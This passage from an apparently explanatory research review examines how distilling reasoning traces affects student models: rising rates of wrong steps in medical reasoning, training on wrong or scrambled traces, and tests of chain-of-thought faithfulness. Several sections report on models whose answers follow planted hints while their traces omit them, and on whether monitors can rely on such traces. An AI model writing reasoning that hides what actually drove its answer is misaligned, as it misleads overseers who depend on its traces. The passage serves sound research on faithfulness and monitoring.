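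Sorting questions this way slightly exaggerates the pattern, because a vote that was already right can only get worse and a wrong one can only improve. Some close votes would also flip if the same student answered again. But chance is very unlikely to explain an average shift of 28 points.

Training raised the average share of right answers from 71.4% to 76.2%, but it raised the accuracy of the majority vote by almost ten points. Before training, the vote was only 3.3 points more accurate than the average answer because the student tended to repeat the same mistake. After training, the vote was 8.2 points more accurate, so the student's mistakes were apparently more scattered and easier to outvote. A student that commits less firmly to one option should also be less overconfident, which is consistent with the better calibration.

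None of this requires the student model to have more medical knowledge. Errors in the reasoning steps rose in all five groups, including the one whose answers improved most.

### Where the effect stops

Jiang and colleagues trained four more students on DeepSeek's solutions and tested them on 500 questions, with one answer to each:

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong steps before | Wrong steps after |
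|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6 | 76.6 | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.8 | 31.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8 | 84.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 | 73.6 | 31.2 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 49.1 |

Larger students declined less, and Mistral-7B, the weakest, improved on both measures. Its gain in trace accuracy is doubtful, however, because the judge labeled 14.9% of its steps uncertain after training, up from 0.1%. If those steps count as wrong, its error rate hardly changes (56.5% before and 56.7% after).

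*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) provides better evidence that some students' traces improve, because it checked the facts in each step against medical textbooks. Fine-tuning the base model Qwen2.5-7B on medical reasoning raised the share of correct steps from 49.7% to 63.4%. But a separate score for how much each step helped another model predict the right answer fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Like Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B had a high error rate before fine-tuning.

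Training did not improve Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MedMCQA, a second set of medical exam questions (59.6% before, 59.4% after), but the share of its reasoning steps that were wrong rose from 32.2% to 49.5%.

Outside medicine the changes were smaller. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a student trained the same way went from 92.6% to 94.6% accuracy, and the share of its steps that were wrong fell from 9.2% to 8.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy stayed at about 92.5% while the share of wrong steps rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. Jiang and colleagues don't count this as a replication because the teacher's own steps were less accurate than the untrained student's, though they do count MedMCQA, where accuracy didn't improve either. The effect seems much weaker in arithmetic but may not be absent.

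### Foreign style or missing knowledge

The idea that a student model can copy an expert's manner without the expertise is older than reasoning models. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Raters judged about 70% of the students' replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The students had learned to sound confident and well organised, but their factual knowledge had not improved.

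Missing knowledge alone can't explain the medical result, because the student lacked the same knowledge before training, when far fewer of its reasoning steps were wrong. Either the new style leads it to make claims it has no basis for, or training damaged knowledge it already had.

The student results in the table support the new style as an explanation, provided that a student's knowledge limits how accurately it can reason in that style. The three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters started with 31%, 31% and 57% of their steps wrong, and all finished between 45% and 51%. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B started with almost the same error rate, but the larger model finished 12 percentage points lower. Once students write like DeepSeek, their error rates seem to depend on their knowledge, which usually increases with model size. The ARC-Challenge result also fits this explanation, because the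 same teacher did no clear harm in a subject that the student had nearly mastered.

When Qwen3-8B learned from Qwen3-14B, a weaker teacher than DeepSeek, its share of wrong steps rose to 41.1%, about half the rise that DeepSeek's solutions caused. Its majority-vote accuracy rose to 78.8%. The student probably isn't just copying its teachers' mistakes, because Qwen3-14B makes more of them than DeepSeek. The smaller rise in wrong steps could be because Qwen3-14B presumably writes more like the student, or because it knows less than DeepSeek and may make fewer claims that are beyond the student's knowledge. This comparison can't separate the two explanations.

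Forgetting may also contribute. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reported that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly and make more false statements after learning them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, traced this to interference between similar names. After a model learned that an invented place called "Bergadena" is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning a million invented facts of this kind lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while learning a million facts about random codes lowered it by at most four.

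Medical text is full of similar drug and disease names, so the same interference could well occur there. But Kaplan and colleagues used one-line questions and counted only facts that the model had known before. Their results don't cover claims that a student model never had the knowledge to make.

Training on reasoning traces can also weaken factual recall. Yao, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek's distilled students on two sets of factual questions in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025). The student built from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 25.6%, while the original model averaged 35.2%. Students built from larger Qwen models lost less than three points, though.

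Another model's style probably contributes to the medical result, but it seems to do the most harm where the student lacks the knowledge to support it. Jiang and colleagues did not train a student on its own correct solutions to the same questions, which would have shown how much of the harm comes from another model's writing. They also did not test the student before and after training with short factual questions about the claims it got wrong. If it still answered them correctly after training, the new style would be the better explanation for the errors.

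Supplying the missing fact may help, whatever led the student to make a false claim. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, used a model's internal activations to detect steps that were probably wrong, looked up relevant facts and had the model rewrite those steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MedMCQA rose from 57.0% to 81.7%. GPT-5.1 had prepared the facts for each test in advance, so an ordinary medical textbook might help less.

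## Wrong and corrupted traces: does the student use the reasoning it writes?

A model that gives the right diagnosis after several false steps may not have got its answer from those steps. For example, it might settle on an option before reasoning and then write a justification. Jiang and colleagues tested their distilled medical model for this by cutting its traces off after each step, making it answer at once, and reading the probability of the option it would eventually choose. If the model had already settled on an option, that probability would have been high from the start. It was not, which ruled out this simple explanation.

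A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a faithful step. The model's activations must encode what the step says, and that encoding must help cause the output. Nobody can check this for every line of a long trace, so researchers use indirect tests.

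### How researchers test faithfulness

In the most common test, a researcher cuts the trace short, inserts a mistake into it or replaces it with random text, and then makes the model answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the original text.

Another test plants a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C but its trace never gives the professor's opinion as a reason, the trace has left out something that affected the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a newer test, which measures how much a trace helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a slightly changed problem.

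These tests can disagree. Suppose a model works out 7 × 8 internally before writing "7 × 8 = 56". The line accurately describes what the model did, but deleting it wouldn't change the answer. Another model might follow a hint, write a plausible argument for the hinted option, and copy its answer from the argument's last line. Changing that line would change the answer, even though the trace doesn't show that the model chose the option because of the hint.

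Li and colleagues tried a more direct test on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looking for security flaws in code. They neutralised a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw, which changed its verdict on 15 of 59 problems. Neutralising random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts, so the evidence that the direction plays a causal role is only suggestive.

Even a faithful trace may not help a reader catch mistakes. In the same study, three judge models received the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their majority label was right 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time.

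### Learning from solutions with wrong answers

Chandra and colleagues found that training on wrong solutions can make students better, whereas it should make them worse if they learn only from the truth of each step. They had Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, write 64 solutions to each training problem in MATH. Where a problem had both right and wrong answers, they kept one solution of each kind. They also asked the model for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with the right-answer solutions in different proportions.

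The table shows how Gemma-2-2B did on 500 test problems after training on each set. The starting loss is the average surprisal per token when training begins.

| Training text | Starting loss | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 0.86 | 17% |
| Model solutions, right answers | 0.57 | 23% |
| Model solutions, wrong answers | 0.58 | 19% |
| 25% completely flawed | 0.55 | 18% |
| 50% completely flawed | 0.59 | 14% |
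| 75% completely flawed | 0.58 | 12% |
| All completely flawed | 0.59 | 8% |

The two-point advantage of wrong-answer solutions over human ones amounts to ten problems. The untrained student also solved 17% when its prompt included four worked examples, so the human solutions were a weak baseline. The result is stronger on GSM8K's school-level problems, where Gemma-2-2B scored 40% after training on wrong-answer solutions and 29% after training on human ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 59% and 39%, respectively.

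On GSM8K, training on wrong-answer solutions worked slightly better than training on right-answer ones, but the two sets covered different problems. The teacher rarely made mistakes on GSM8K, so the 594 wrong solutions came from problems it found relatively hard, while the right solutions were a random sample.

A solution can reach a wrong answer even when most of its reasoning is sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the teacher's wrong-answer solutions and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten right-answer solutions and found four fundamentally flawed. One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from six if the four must include English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. A student who takes English and exactly one mathematics course must pick two of the three remaining subjects. The teacher's solution picks only one, but there are three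 ways to pick either one or two subjects from three, so the total is still the correct nine.

When the reasoning was thoroughly wrong, the student fell to 8%, below the 12% it had scored with a plain prompt before training. So students can learn from solutions that contain mistakes, but they need some sound steps.

Correctness matters more in Countdown, a game of combining three or four numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B solved 36% of the test problems after training on correct traces and 16% after training on wrong ones. The gap was similar for Llama-3.1-8B (38% and 21%) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (34% and 18%). A word problem trace with a slip at the end still shows a sound method, but a wrong Countdown trace never shows a successful search, because finding the right combination is the whole task.

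### What the starting loss measures

The starting loss, which measures how close a text is to the student's own distribution, separates the human solutions from the model-written ones. But all six model-written sets started between 0.55 and 0.59, while their scores ranged from 8% to 23%, so the starting loss is almost no use for judging whether the reasoning is good.

Averaging explains much of this. If one wrong number in a 200-token solution has a surprisal of 5, and the right number would have had a surprisal of 1, the average surprisal rises by only 0.02. Most of the other tokens are phrasing and layout, which a wrong solution can share with a correct one. The average is also higher for text that skips routine steps, as human solutions often do.

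A paraphrasing experiment comes closer to isolating style. Gemma-2-27B reworded the human solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new details. Training on the reworded solutions instead of the originals raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. Gemma-2-9B reached only 34% with the teacher's own correct solutions, though chance could explain a three-point gap on 500 problems.

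However, the rewording hardly changed the measured closeness. It lowered perplexity from 4.00 to 3.87, a drop of about 0.03 in average surprisal, while the starting losses of human and model solutions differ by almost 0.3. Either a few important tokens became much easier to predict, which an average would hide, or the rewording helped in another way, perhaps by making the steps more explicit.

### Shuffled and swapped traces

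Researchers have also trained students on traces that make no sense at all. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, fine-tuned small models on short explanations by Mistral-7B and put each explanation either before or after the answer. They then shuffled the words. These are GPT-2's scores on a set of commonsense questions:

| Explanation | Before the answer | After the answer |
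|---|---|---|
| Intact | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Shuffled | 34.6 | 69.6 |

Without explanations, the score was 63.1. An explanation written after the answer can't affect that answer, but training on it can still improve the student. Shuffling the explanation's words hardly reduced this benefit when the explanation followed the answer, but severely hurt performance when it came first.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch on traces of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and gives each a score f = g + h, where g is the distance travelled from the start and h is an estimate of the distance left. A cell five moves from the start, and three columns and four rows from the goal, scores 5 + (3 + 4) = 12. At each step, the algorithm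 explores the cell on the list with the lowest score. The checker replays a model's trace and rejects it if, for example, it enters a wall or explores a cell that was not yet on the list.

For the swapped training sets, the researchers paired each maze with a trace from a different maze but kept the original maze's correct path as the answer. They trained separate models on corridor mazes and on more open, cave-like ones. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved and, among the solved mazes, the percentage with a valid trace.

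| Training | Corridors solved | Valid traces | Caves solved | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 97.7 | 56.2 | 81.1 |
| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 0 | 89.1 | 0 |
| Correct traces, then RL | 89.6 | 98.2 | 89.1 | 43.4 |
| Swapped traces, then RL | 99.5 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |

A model trained on corridor mazes without traces solved only 10%, so traces about the wrong maze helped a lot, and at least as much as correct ones. Reinforcement learning (RL) that rewarded only the solution made the cave model much more accurate but nearly halved the share of valid traces.

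A swapped trace contains no information about the maze the model has to solve. But the model performs computation at every token it writes, and that computation can draw on the maze, so the extra computation may help it find a path that the trace doesn't describe. Wadhwa and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect when they put identical filler tokens before the answer. GPT-2 improved with up to about 11 of them, but never did as well as it did with real explanations.

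Consistency may matter too. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. *Position* (2025) suggests that the benefit may come from a consistent pattern in the training text, whatever the text means. This would also fit the harm from shuffled explanations, since random word order gives the student no pattern to learn.

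In the mazes, models that wrote irrelevant traces were at least as accurate as models trained on correct ones. A right answer after a readable trace therefore doesn't show that the model reached the answer by those steps, though people often treat it as evidence that it did. Models trained on correct traces may still use them.

### Where the content does matter

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on synthetic word problems and found much clearer benefits from meaningful text. They trained small models from scratch on problems that need up to 15 operations. They corrupted each trace by either replacing it with another problem's trace or shuffling the tokens in its opening sentences. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

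| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

The model trained on swapped traces got 82% right overall, compared with 88% for a model with no trace. Most of the problems were short enough to solve without written steps. On the longer ones, only the models with mostly intact traces did well. Unlike in the mazes, irrelevant text gave no advantage, and neither study explains the difference.

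Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace before a right answer. This happened in 0.5% of its right answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% on those with 20 and 31.6% on those with 23. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no grammar or arithmetic errors, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to see that they were wrong.

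In one of the paper's problems, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands still gets the right total. Some of the other right answers are probably luck, since always answering zero would score about 15% on these problems.

Training time may also affect the gap. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to compare and sort items. Partway through training, the models often gave right answers after wrong traces. The traces and answers became consistent only later, and harder tasks delayed this.

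All these models learned from scratch on artificial problems, so they are a poor guide to how often a distilled student's traces are invalid. Pretrained students provide some evidence. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the mazes and got largely similar results. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) compared several kinds of training trace for question answering. DeepSeek-R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B, and traces that a program had generated and could verify gave the lowest accuracy. On one test, up to 52% of Llama-3.2-1B's responses had a correct trace followed by a wrong answer.

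### Do distilled models follow their traces?

DeepSeek's distilled students seem to depend on the reasoning they write. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025, *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*) asked models for an answer before any reasoning and again afterwards, on multiple-choice questions about common sense, science and law-school logic. Three of DeepSeek's students changed their answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-trained models and 24% for two models trained with reinforcement learning, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B.

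The difference is partly because the distilled students were much less certain at the start. A model that guesses at random among four options and then reasons to an answer will change its choice 75% of the time. So the figure shows that these students need to write something before they can answer well, but not that each step contributes to the answer.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer as the trace grew. In the distilled students, that probability often jumped near the end, frequently at the last step. They take this as a sign that the whole trace was necessary, but a trace usually states its conclusion in the last step, and a model could copy the answer from there.

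Their hint test shows that a student's answer can depend on a trace that leaves out the reason for it. When a hint changed a distilled student's answer and the trace didn't acknowledge the hint, the probability of the hinted option still often rose gradually over the trace, which suggests the trace was moving the student towards that answer. In the reinforcement-learning models, the probability was high from the start, even when the trace did acknowledge the hint.

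Tests inside the network also suggest that the answer depends on the trace. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that the answer tokens of DeepSeek's students consistently attended to the trace, and that small changes to the trace's activations could flip the answer.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, found less favourable results for distilled models. They replaced the written reasoning steps with random ones and, in a separate test, added a wrong suggestion to the prompt. Ideally, a model would change its answer in response to the random steps but not the suggestion. Distilled models had much the same faults as ordinary chat models, while models trained with reinforcement learning came closer to the ideal.

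The two studies measure different things. A student may need its trace and still be easily swayed by a suggestion. Lewis-Lim and colleagues would class such a student as dependent on its trace, while Fu and colleagues would class it as flawed. How much the trace matters also depends on the task. With random steps, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82% to 4% on multiplication but stayed above 99% on addition, which it could evidently do without the steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise concludes that the trace's importance varies with the difficulty of the task.

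### Inherited pivotal sentences

A few sentences in a trace, such as a plan or a remark that something has gone wrong, have an outsized effect on what follows. Interpretability researchers call them thought anchors. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student comes to focus on the same sentences as its teacher.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on traces from a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In each model, they identified the attention heads (components that draw information from earlier text) that repeatedly attend to a few earlier sentences. They then gave both models 128 of the teacher's traces as input and ranked the sentences by how much attention those heads gave them.

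| | MATH, before | MATH, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of rankings | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of top five | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The overlap is the number of sentences in both models' top fives divided by the number in at least one. A rise from 0.33 to 0.41 means the two models went from sharing about 2.5 of their top five sentences to about 2.9.

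Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's anchors, but most of the agreement existed before training. The comparison also lacks a student trained on other text, so the increase might come from practice with long mathematical traces in general. Both models were reading the teacher's writing, so the results don't show what the student attends to in its own.

*ReJump* (2025) mapped how the students' own traces moved between partial solutions. In most cases the pattern was more like the teacher's than the base model's. A student can therefore pick up the pattern of a teacher's reasoning, but this doesn't establish that the two models perform the same computation.

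### Foreign traces and the student's own

The training loss suggests why a distilled student might depend on its trace without the trace being faithful. For a problem x, a trace z and an answer a, the loss splits into two parts:

− log Q(z | x) − log Q(a | x, z)

The loss on the answer is small if the student copies the answer from the end of the trace, where the teacher has usually stated it. Training on traces from any source therefore encourages the student's answer to depend somewhat on the trace. The loss on the trace rewards the student for writing what the teacher wrote, whether or not the student can do the work behind each step. A large teacher might write that a number is divisible by 17 because it has worked out the remainder internally. A small student learns to write similar sentences even if it can't do the division.

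A student's own traces contain only steps that it could already produce, so this mismatch should be smaller. They can still be unfaithful, especially if the model knew the answer before writing them. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) changed only whether the model saw the answer while writing the training traces, and found that showing it the answer lowered the MATH-500 score by 16.2 points. Most of the drop came from traces that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it. Checking final answers can't filter out these traces, because they all end with the correct answer.

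Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, makes the model's answers depend more on its traces. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 needed their individual steps, while most other leading models tested did not, but the models in this comparison differ in far more than their training method. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) followed models through training and found no general increase in how much the answer depended on the trace, partly because the models could solve many of the tasks without one.

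Fu and colleagues come closest to comparing another model's traces with a student's own, by contrasting distillation with reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also rewards right answers, so the two methods differ in more than which model wrote the text. None of these studies trains two copies of one student on the same problems, one on a teacher's correct traces and the other on the student's own, and then compares them by altering the traces and planting hints.

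*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a procedure suitable for half of that experiment. A frozen copy of the student, given extra instructions that the student never sees, writes traces that explain how it used or rejected a hint, and the student then trains on them. For the other half, a second copy of the student would train on traces written by a different model.
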